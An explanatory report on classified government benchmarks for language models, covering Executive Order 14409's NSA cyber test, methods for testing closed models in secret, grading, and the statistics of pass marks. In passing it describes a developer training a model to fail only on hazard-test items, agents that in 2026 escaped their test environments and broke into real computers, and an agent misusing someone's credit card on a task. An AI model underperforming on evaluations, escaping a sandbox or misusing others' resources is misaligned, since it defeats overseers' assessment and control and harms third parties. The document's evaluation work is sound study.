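# Testing deployed language models against classified benchmarks: feasibility, validity and leakage

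## What a classified benchmark is and what governments use it for

A classified benchmark is a test for language models that a government keeps wholly or partly secret by law and uses to decide how to treat a model. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text. People use language models to answer questions, write software and, with tools attached, operate other computers. Most tests of these models are public, so anyone can download the questions, run a model on them and dispute the published score. Only officials and the people they authorize can do this with a classified benchmark, and everyone else has to decide how far to trust a result they cannot reproduce.

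The main current example is Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It instructs several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), to build a classified test of the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, roughly their skill at breaking into computer systems or protecting them. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, traces the order to the AI company Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with striking abilities of this kind.

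### The parts of a test

In an invented example, a defence ministry writes 100 short computer programs, hides one security flaw in each, and has a language model look for the flaws. The benchmark consists of the 100 programs, called items, and a scoring rule that gives one point for naming the faulty line and nothing for any other answer. The ministry also sets a pass mark, or threshold, of 70 points and decides to treat models that reach it differently from those that don't. Model A scores 74.

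The score of 74 applies only to the set-up that was tested. People use a model as part of a deployed system, which also includes its instructions, tools, filters and settings. Model A might score 85 with a tool that lets it run the programs, and 10 behind a filter that refuses questions about security flaws. If the ministry reports only the model's name, readers cannot tell which set-up it tested.

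A benchmark counts as classified if the law protects its items, pass mark or results as a state secret. A government can decide separately whether to hide each of these. Hiding the items makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. If the government hides the pass mark, a developer cannot aim for a score just on the favourable side of it. Hiding the results keeps outsiders, including hostile governments, from learning which models are good at finding flaws.

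A private benchmark also has hidden items, but they are unclassified, and the owner just keeps them from the public and from developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, may already have a benchmark like this. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* briefly mentions a NIST testbed, launched in July 2026, that measures models on "sequestered data", but it does not specify whether any of the data are classified. The owner of a private benchmark can show the items to any outside expert, whereas an official who did so with classified items could face prosecution unless the expert held a security clearance and had a reason to see them.

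Governments have long published thresholds while keeping their assessment methods secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives the example of export controls. The rules specified encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures so that companies could work out their obligations, but the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She wants a similar public screen for AI models, based on computing power or stated abilities. However, a company can check its own product's key length, whereas a developer can't use a threshold of "70 out of 100" without having seen the 100 items. A public threshold for AI models would have to refer to something developers can measure themselves. Training compute is the obvious candidate, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

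### Fitness tests and hazard tests

If the ministry wants a tool for checking its own software, it is running a fitness test, which a model passes by scoring at or above the pass mark. Model A, with 74, gets the contract. If the ministry is instead worried about criminals using model A against hospitals, it can use the same 100 programs as a hazard test, a test of dangerous ability, which a model clears by scoring *below* the pass mark. Model A does not clear it with the same 74 points, and the ministry may ask for a delay or for limits on who can use the model.

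The two tests also differ in which scoring error causes a false pass, where the ministry clears a model it should have stopped, or a false fail, where it stops a model it should have cleared. On the fitness test, a score that is too high causes a false pass, and the ministry buys a tool that misses flaws. On the hazard test, a score that is too low causes a false pass, and a capable hacking tool is released without special precautions.

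A company that wants the contract benefits from a higher score, whether it gets one by building a better model or by obtaining the test items. A company facing the hazard test, by contrast, may prefer a low score. It has little reason to help the testers find the instructions and tools that produce the model's best performance. If it had the items, it could in principle train the model to fail only on those while keeping the skill elsewhere.

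The strength of this second pull depends on what follows from a high score, and the events of summer 2026 are suggestive. According to the Center for American Progress, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on June 12, which made them unavailable to the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the wider launch was approved only in July. De Mooy puts the Anthropic shutdown at nineteen days and the restricted OpenAI release at two weeks. A company that watched this would have a commercial reason to keep its score below the threshold. But both episodes began before the classified test was due, so they are evidence of what developers may fear and tell us little about what a high score on that test actually brings. Developers also have a reason to score well, because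 they can sell a model's skill at finding flaws to people who defend networks. None of this shows that any company has held a score down on purpose.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers the test. It gives the government 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to develop the benchmarking process and design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Both tasks are assigned to the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War (acting through the Director of the NSA), and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). They must consult the White House Chief of Staff (through the National Cyber Director), the President's science and technology adviser, and the Secretary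 of Commerce (through the Director of NIST).

NIST includes the small Commerce Department centre that tests advanced models. The centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It already had testing agreements with some developers. Under Section 3, however, NIST is only consulted, and the Director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the determination.

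The Director's role is less clear than most summaries suggest. Section 3(a) tells the agencies to assess models' cyber abilities and to "determine the threshold" at which a model should become a "covered frontier model". The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the Director. Read strictly, this means the Director sets the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean the Director has the final say on whether a given model crosses the threshold, which is a natural reading but departs slightly from the wording. Perhaps the same office both sets the threshold and applies it to individual models.

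The order is also imprecise about what is secret. Section 3(a) classifies the benchmarking process, and so the test items, but does not expressly classify the threshold, or pass mark. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the threshold is classified too. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which lets officials choose who receives the results.

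Section 3(b) describes the voluntary framework. A developer may:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model, under confidentiality and security conditions, for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get the model early.

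The 30 days in the second item end when the model is released to trusted partners, though news reports often shorten this to "30 days before release". Those partners may have the model for some time before the public does, so the government could have access more than a month before the public.

Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The Center for American Progress argues that the June export controls and the OpenAI delay amount to licensing anyway. Section 3 gives the government no means of stopping a release, so if they do, the power came from somewhere else.

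Developers give access voluntarily, but they may not be able to refuse the assessment itself. Breaking Defense (2026), a trade publication, noted that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking and may never learn how their model did. That seems consistent with Section 3(a), which does not mention the developer's consent, although the NSA would still need someone to give it the model to test it before release. A developer who disagrees with the outcome has little basis for challenging it. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, points to the classified record and the lack of a defined standard for designation. Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

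### What a designation means

The threshold sorts models only by cyber ability, and those above it are covered frontier models. A result below it shows, at most, that a model displayed less than a certain level of skill at attacking or defending computers on the day of the test, in the set-up the testers used. The model may still give bad medical advice, leak its users' files or help somebody make a poison, and the order's test is not designed to detect any of these problems. The absence of a designation therefore does not prove that a model is fit for a hospital or a ministry. According to Semafor's *View*, a commentary on the framework, there was little expectation that anyone could truly certify an AI model as "safe", and the real use of the process was to give the government a head start on what is coming.

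Designation can also lead the government to help defenders get a model. Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models". The ability that makes a model hazardous also makes it useful for defense. The NSA's test works as a hazard test, because a model that crosses the threshold comes to the security agencies' attention before release, but a high score is also a reason for the government to want the model.

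Fitness for government use is covered in a different document, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which Trump issued three days after the order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A test of hacking skill would not show whether a system meets any of these requirements.

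### The framework of August 2026 and what followed

In July, the Congressional Research Service noted that the order does not define "covered frontier model". It also said the scheme could miss dangerous models if large developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. The framework was supposed to fill some of these gaps. In early August a White House official told Axios that it was complete, but the White House would not publish it. The official said material could be unclassified without the White House having to "broadcast" it to everybody.

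The public therefore knows the framework's contents only through unnamed people who attended or heard about meetings with industry. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. It excludes open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release. During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can access them and detailed access logs. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they plan to release. Semafor, citing a Politico report, adds that the vetting would cover only US developers' top products.

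If these accounts are accurate, the order and the framework define the same term differently. Under the order, a model is covered if its cyber ability meets a threshold. The reported framework also requires the model to be closed and state of the art. An open model could therefore score far above the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the review, even though its developer cannot take it back after release. Because "state of the art" is relative, a model could also lose coverage when a competitor releases a better one, even though its own cyber ability has not changed. An unpublished document may reconcile the two definitions.

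The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, had requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, published on the group's own site. The government answered on October 30. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), on the website Bot Mutiny, links to the government's letter and reports that officials found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. One record is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, which officials withheld under three exemptions, including one for classified information. That exemption seems hard to reconcile with the August remark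 about things being unclassified, though an agency may claim several exemptions for different parts of one document.

In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI, but Order 14409 keeps its old wording because the order that introduced the term does not require agencies to alter earlier presidential actions (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). The force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a commissioned report on AI risk and a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents, but no discussion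 of new laws or rules. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* likewise mentions recommendations under existing authorities. On December 3 members of the force met companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates they agreed, including the end of 2026 for hiring external auditors. None of these reports mentions a role for the force in the classified test, although Clayton also heads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA.

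CAISI has a role, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, but it is unclear what that role is. The article relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described a centre that had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that had stopped publishing its research.

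No designation of a particular model appears to have become public by early December 2026. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part. Officials may share results only "as appropriate", so several models may have been designated, or none.

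## How a secret test is run on a model its developer also keeps secret

The defence ministry in the earlier example wants to test model A on its 100 flawed programs without showing them to the developer. The developer will not hand over the model's weights, the billions of numbers the model learned in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model without paying and without its filters. A model can normally answer a question only if the question and the weights are on the same computer. So either one side must put its secret on the other's machines, or they must find a machine they both trust.

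### Testing on the developer's servers

The easiest way is for the ministry to open an account and send each program over the network, as any customer would. The developer's servers run the model and return the answer. The weights stay with the developer, but its servers receive every item in readable form. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), a paper on running private benchmarks, points out that the evaluator then has to trust the developer not to train on the items. The items can also leak through the servers' query logs.

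A developer's promise isn't enough to protect a classified benchmark, because the items could still reach people without security clearances. The ministry would need servers approved for classified material, and ordinary commercial servers aren't. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to federal customers in August through a service authorized under FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. But FedRAMP is for unclassified data.

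If the ministry uses an ordinary account, it tests what users get, filters included. But according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, models with reduced or removed safeguards. That makes sense for a hazard test, because a criminal might find a wording that gets past the filter. Model A's score of 10 behind a filter shows only that the filter stopped the ministry's wording of the questions. For a fitness test, the ministry should leave the filter on, so that the score counts any refusals to discuss security flaws, which would make the tool useless to it.

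The ministry also cannot easily check which model it is testing. It sees only the text of the model's replies, and the developer could in principle have connected the ministry to a different version from the one the public uses.

### Moving the weights into a government facility

Alternatively, the developer copies the weights onto government machines and the ministry runs the test there. The developer never sees the test items, but it gives up physical control of its most valuable asset and has to rely on a contract and the government's security to protect it.

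None of this is a problem for open models, whose weights are already public. CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) describes a March 2026 notice in which NIST sought contractors to run such models for CAISI's evaluations. Less public information is available about closed models. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, an article on remarks by the NSA's deputy director, lists a company-hosted service and a government-controlled environment among the ways the NSA could access a model. Kosiba did not confirm whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

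A government facility also needs enough computing power. Classified networks cannot connect to the public internet, as Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence* explains, so an agency cannot simply rent commercial chips. It needs advanced chips on its own isolated network, with the electricity and liquid cooling to run them. The Next Web reported that a shortage of these chips had left US spy agencies unable to fully install or test the latest AI tools. At least one agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites, has built a cluster of graphics processors for experimenting with AI models, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*.

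The weights in the facility may be identical to those in the developer's public service when they arrive, but they go out of date when the developer updates that service. The rest of the deployed system probably differs. The developer's filters and search tools run on its own servers, so somebody has to rebuild them inside the facility or run the test without them. The chips can also affect the results. Key4biz reports that Anthropic's Mythos works better on the newest chips but can run on older ones. If a test has a time limit, a model on slow chips gets fewer attempts at each item and may score lower, which makes a false pass more likely on a hazard test. Defense One, citing the New York Times, says the NSA is already using "versions" of Mythos on an experimental basis. It is unclear how closely those match what Anthropic's other customers have.

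### Sending cleared evaluators to the developer

The ministry's staff can also carry the items to the developer's offices. The developer sets aside machines with a copy of model A, disconnects them from its network and puts them in a room approved for secret material. The evaluators load the items, run the test and take the storage drives with them. The weights stay in the building, so the evaluators don't get a copy of the model.

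Only the evaluators are supposed to see the test items, but running a large model and fixing it when it crashes takes engineers who know the system. If those engineers have clearances, they may see some of the items and will remember them when they return to work on the next model. If they don't have clearances, the evaluators must run the model without them and will probably get worse performance from it.

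In other respects, this arrangement can come close to the system that users get. The developer already has the right chips and can install its own tools and filters on the disconnected machines, but anything that needs the internet will be missing.

It is unclear how often US agencies work this way. NIST writes that CAISI's agreements "support testing in classified environments" but does not say whose environments they are. The unpublished August framework reportedly provides for high-security environments with limits on which employees have access, which would fit either a developer's site or a government one.

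### Hiding each side's secret from the other

Rajore and colleagues built TRUCE, an open-source platform that supports several ways of running a private benchmark. Two of them are meant to hide both the test items from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator.

One way uses protected hardware, called a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed part of a computer that even the company operating the computer cannot look into. A test runs as follows:

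1. The sealed environment publishes an encryption key. Anyone can lock a file with this key, but only the environment can unlock it.
2. The developer locks the weights with the key, the ministry locks the items, and both send in their files.
3. Inside the environment, the computer unlocks both files, runs the model on the items and marks the answers.
4. Only the result comes out.

Both sides have to check what program is running on the chip before they send anything, because a program could be written to output the test items along with the score. They also have to trust the chip's maker.

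The other way uses cryptography and needs no sealed chip. As a simplified example, suppose one of the weights is 7. The developer splits it into two random-looking numbers that add up to 7, say 52 and −45, keeps one and sends the other to the ministry. Neither number reveals the 7 on its own. The ministry splits its test items in the same way. Each side then calculates with its own pieces, and they combine the results only at the end to get the score. Each side can add its pieces alone, but multiplying requires them to exchange messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications for every word. EzPC, the cryptographic system in TRUCE, is more elaborate but uses the same idea. Both sides must know the model's architecture, or how its parts fit together, so the weights are the only part of the model that stays hidden. Protected hardware can hide the architecture as well. The most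 efficient versions of the cryptographic method also assume that both sides follow the procedure honestly.

Rajore and colleagues timed both methods against an ordinary machine that receives the model and the items unprotected. For the language models they tried, the seconds per item were:

| Model | Items in the test | Ordinary machine | Protected hardware | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,821 | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.322 |
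| Airavata | 5,010 | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 12.157 |
| Llama2-7B | 5,153 | 0.05298 | 0.05354 | 12.269 |

Llama2-7B ran about 1% slower on protected hardware than on the ordinary machine, and about 230 times slower with cryptography. The full test of 5,153 items would take under five minutes on the ordinary machine. With cryptography, it would take about 17.5 hours, and the two sides' computers would exchange about 199 terabytes of data. Airavata, a Hindi model, ran more than 1,400 times slower with cryptography.

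Rajore and colleagues call the cryptographic overhead "tractable", which seems fair for short questions that a model can answer overnight. But they took their timings on samples of 100 tokens (words or parts of words). A model working through a long hacking task might read and write 500,000 tokens in a single attempt, which would take about 17 hours at the same rate per token, even with Llama2-7B, a tiny model by the standards of 2026. These methods have been getting more efficient, so the 2024 figures may be out of date, but the methods would have to improve a great deal to be useful here. Protected hardware looks far more practical, but the experiment used only one graphics processor per machine. The largest models run on many at once, and all of those processors and the links between them would need protection.

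Hiding the weights also makes it harder to establish which model the ministry tested. The ministry cannot inspect the file the developer sent in, which might contain a weaker model than the one on sale. Rajore and colleagues address the reverse problem, in which a benchmark owner shows good items to an auditor and then uses bad ones in the real test. The owner first makes a cryptographic commitment to every item, which hides the item from the auditor but prevents the owner from changing it later. The auditor picks some commitments at random and asks the owner to reveal the items behind them. During the test, the protected hardware checks that the items match the commitments. A developer could commit to its weights in the same way. Somebody could later check that the same weights are running in its public service, but only if the developer gave them access to the systems behind it.

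The audit requires showing some of the test items to an outsider. If fewer than 95% of a benchmark's items are sound, the chance that 100 randomly chosen items are all sound is at most about 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6%. So 100 sound items give the auditor good reason to trust the whole benchmark. In a benchmark of 5,000 items, the auditor would see only 2% of them. The ministry has only 100 items, so its auditor would see the entire test.

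CAISI has begun studying such methods. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement in March with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for computing across organizations. CAISI and OpenMined plan to use OpenMined's program PySyft, which ExecutiveGov says lets researchers analyse data without seeing it or getting a copy. The agreement is for cases where the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential, for reasons that NIST says include national security. But the announcement is about research and voluntary standards, with gains in workforce productivity as an example of what to measure, and it does not mention the NSA's test.

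### Scoring the answers

Once the model has answered, something has to mark the answers, and with thousands of them it is usually a program.

The simplest scoring method is exact match. The program compares the model's answer with a stored one, so if the flaw is on line 212, "212" gets a point and anything else gets nothing. TRUCE describes scoring as a comparison like this. The method takes little compute and is easy to run inside protected hardware, but it is crude, because a model that writes "the flaw is on line 212" may lose the point unless the program can extract the number.

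If the ministry asks for a repaired program instead of a line number, the scorer can install the repair, launch the known attack, and check that the attack fails and the program still does its job. A model might still pass with a bad repair, for example by deleting a feature that the checks don't cover.

Scoring some answers, such as a plan for getting into a hospital's network, takes judgment, and evaluators often use a second language model as the grader. The grader is given the item, the answer and a marking guide, and returns a score. On a classified test, this input includes everything that is secret, so the ministry must run the grader on machines cleared for the same material and cannot send the answers to a commercial service. If the best grader is a closed model, the ministry needs its weights too, which raises the original problem again. Choosing a grader from the same developer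 hardly helps. An open model avoids this problem but may be too weak to grade the tested model's answers. The ministry would also want people with clearances to re-mark a sample by hand.

None of these methods necessarily checks how the model reached its answer. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* cites researcher Sayash Kapoor as noting that earlier methods checked only the final outcome, such as whether a flight was booked, and missed mistakes along the way. Checking only the outcome would give full marks to an agent that tried someone else's credit card before booking the right flight.

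Some of the general method is public even when the test items are secret. By February 2026, CAISI had released and invited comments on a draft of best practices for automated benchmark evaluations, according to NIST (2026).

### Why agents need a sealed network

An agent is a model with tools that let it act over many steps, such as running commands or opening web pages. If it has an internet connection during a test, it may look up the answer or paste a secret item into a search engine. An agent trying to break into a practice target may also attack a real one. In 2026, agents from more than one developer got out of their tests and broke into real organizations' computers.

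Evaluators therefore build a closed network with copies of whatever the agent needs, such as target machines, software libraries and perhaps some fake websites. Even inside a classified network, which is already cut off from the internet, the test needs its own sealed network, because an agent that escaped from its test machine could otherwise reach other classified information.

Sealing off the test makes it less like real use. A hacker's agent can search for a newly published weakness or download a tool, but the model being tested can use only the information and tools that the evaluators included. This may lower its score, so a dangerous model could again pass a hazard test.

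### What US agencies have done so far

CAISI has the longest public record. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them, MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers will therefore let a government body test their models before release, but it is unclear from the NIST figure how many of the tests used classified items or which of the four arrangements CAISI chose. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article on the new agreements, says the administration did not disclose their details.

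Experts from other agencies can join CAISI's evaluations through a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories among its first members, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. TRAINS has not disclosed its benchmarks, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The best-documented evaluation that CAISI has made public, described in the same article, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine well-known public benchmarks and only one internal one, PortBench, in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language.

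Some evidence suggests that the access has practical value. NIST reports that CAISI, working with the UK's AI Security Institute, found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies published accounts of the improvements they made. Outsiders can no longer see most of this work. After the June executive order, Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Head Topics places the halt in August.

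NIST's other programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), is more like TRUCE. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes it as a testbed with sequestered data, launched in July. A data provider contributes a task and a dataset that the other participants cannot see, and a model provider submits a model. NIST measures the model on the data, tells the data provider how the best models did, and lets the model provider compare its results with those of others. NIST is therefore what Rajore and colleagues call a trusted third party, a host that both sides trust with their secrets. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST plans to take very few outside tests or models in the first of four phases. AITE may show whether companies will accept NIST as a neutral host,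 but these tasks are very different from a classified hacking test.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for US nuclear weapons, has a harder version of the problem. Much of the material for good test questions about nuclear weapons is secret by law, so most of a developer's staff could never see it. The NNSA has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to assess what the company's models know about the subject. In 2025 they announced a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic built the classifier using warning signs that the NNSA was able to share. It filters conversations in the deployed system and does not measure how much the model knows, so it cannot replace a benchmark. It does suggest that a government can sometimes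 share a judgment based on secret knowledge without revealing the knowledge.

The NSA's testing depends on computing power that it reportedly lacks. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, May 2026) reported a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies. Key4biz credits the story to the New York Times. The sources are unnamed current and former US officials. The sum is about 900 times CAISI's annual budget, but this comparison overstates the resources for the NSA's tests, because the chips would also serve the CIA and other agencies, and the agencies would mostly need them to use models in daily work. The cost of the tests alone is unclear. The White House had approved the request, but Congress still had to provide the money. Key4biz notes that even then Amazon Web Services and other suppliers would need a long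 time to build classified data centres that can take the new chips.

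## What a pass mark can claim, given chance error

The ministry in the earlier example now wants to buy a tool that finds the flaw in at least 90% of programs like its own. It has enlarged its test to 200 programs and set the pass mark at 180. If it had written 200 different programs of the same kind, the same model would probably have scored a few points higher or lower. A score is therefore an estimate of the model's true rate, the share of all such programs in which it would find the flaw, and a model can wrongly pass or fail by chance.

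### How often luck decides the result

Take a model with a true rate of 88%, which the ministry should reject. If the items are unrelated and the model has an 88% chance on each, the standard error of its score, roughly the typical gap between the score and the true rate, is

√(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.

The model passes if chance raises its score by just 2 percentage points. Adding up the chances of 180 through 200 correct answers gives a 22.7% probability of a false pass. (The usual bell-curve approximation gives 22%.) A model with a true rate of 92%, which the ministry would like to buy, scores below 180 about 12% of the time and gets a false fail. A model with a true rate of exactly 90% passes 56% of the time.

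If the ministry used the same items and mark as a hazard test, the error rates would stay the same but their consequences would be reversed. The 92% model would score below the mark and be free to launch 12% of the time, and the ministry would needlessly stop the 88% model 23% of the time.

Adding items reduces chance error. With 2,000 items and a pass mark of 1,800, the standard error for the 88% model falls to 0.7 points, so that model passes about 0.3% of the time. The 92% model fails less than 0.1% of the time. But the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of items, so ten times as many items make the score about three times as precise. Good items are also expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of CUAD, a test of reading legal contracts that has 510 contracts and cost an estimated $2 million. It also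 lists FrontierMath, with around 300 problems, and MLE Bench, with 75 programming competitions. A classified benchmark also needs writers with security clearances, so it is unlikely to be much bigger.

The ministry sees only the score and has to estimate the true rate from it. The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which for a score of 180 out of 200 gives a 95% confidence interval of 85.8% to 94.2%. Bowyer and colleagues warn against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and recommend other formulas, such as the Wilson interval. In their simulations with 100 items, the textbook method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The method fails at a perfect score, where it gives a standard error of zero and so implies that the model never makes a mistake. The choice of formula hardly matters for 180 out of 200, where the Wilson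 interval runs from 85.1% to 93.4%, but for 100 out of 100 the Wilson interval runs from 96.3% to 100%.

Passing at a 90% mark is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds that a model's true rate is at least 90%. If the ministry wants any model with a true rate below 90% to pass no more than 5% of the time, it must require 188 correct answers out of 200, or 94%. A model with a true rate of 92% would then fail about 82% of the time.

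### The items on the test and the items that might have been

All of this assumes that the ministry cares about programs beyond the 200 on its test, an assumption evaluators often leave unstated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the items that might have been included. A model that gives the same answers every time will score 180 on every run, so its benchmark accuracy is certain. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by about 2 percentage points, because it might have scored higher or lower on a different set of 200 programs.

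The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change a verdict. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, notes that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model was better on the benchmark's questions, but there wasn't enough data to tell whether it was better at that kind of question. A ministry buying a tool for its own future software needs to know the tool's generalized accuracy.

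Keller and colleagues estimate it with generalized linear mixed models, a standard technique in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form, the technique treats each answer as a contest between the model's ability and the item's difficulty:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the chance that the model gets the item right. It is 50% if ability and difficulty are equal, and 88% if ability is 2 units higher. The analyst assumes a distribution for the difficulties, such as a bell curve, and estimates the abilities and difficulties together from the answers of many models. The NIST team used 22 models and three public benchmarks.

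The mixed models gave about the same accuracy figures as simple averages but narrower confidence intervals. They require extra assumptions about the data, which the analyst can at least partly check. They also split the variation in the results into differences between items and inconsistency on the same item. NIST compares two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, on which the tested models averaged roughly 83%. One has word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether a logical argument is valid. On the tables, models were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logical arguments, their answers to the same question varied more, and accuracy differed less between questions. The 83% average doesn't show this difference, which affects how to get a better estimate, because repeating a question helps only when the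 model's answers to it vary.

The difficulty estimates can expose bad items. If strong models fail an item that weak ones get right, the stored answer may be wrong. This check is useful for a secret test because outsiders can't see the items and report errors. The ministry would first have to run a range of models on its items, but perhaps not very many. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated difficulties from 12 models, then repeated the estimate 12 times, leaving out one model each time, and the results stayed stable.

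### Related items and repeated answers

Suppose the ministry saved effort by writing only 40 programs and asking five questions about each. A model that misunderstands a program may get all five questions wrong. In the extreme case, where it always gets all five right or all five wrong, the 200 items provide only as much evidence as 40 independent ones. The 88% model then passes 47% of the time instead of 23%, and the 92% model fails 21% of the time instead of 12%.

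Real benchmarks fall between this extreme and full independence. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared ordinary standard errors with "clustered" ones, which allow for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large. Since precision depends on the square root of the number of items, DROP's 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 unrelated ones. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, so its 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10. An evaluator therefore has to measure the ratio for each test, and can do so with free software such as the library described in *evalci* (2026). An outsider can't measure it for a classified benchmark without knowing which items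 belong together.

Asking a model each question several times also changes what the evaluators know, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently. Miller shows that the variance of the score, which is the square of the standard error, is

(variance between items + average variance within an item ÷ K) ÷ n

where n is the number of items and K is the number of answers per item. In the 200-item test, the standard error for the 88% model is 2.3 points with one answer each. If half the variance comes from wavering on the same item, five answers each will reduce it to 1.8 points. No number of extra answers would get it below 1.6. The ministry would have 1,000 answers by then, and it would be a mistake to treat them as 1,000 independent items, which would give a standard error of 1.0.

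Miller advises against turning down the "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words, to reduce chance error, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the differences between items larger. In one of his examples the smallest achievable variance triples.

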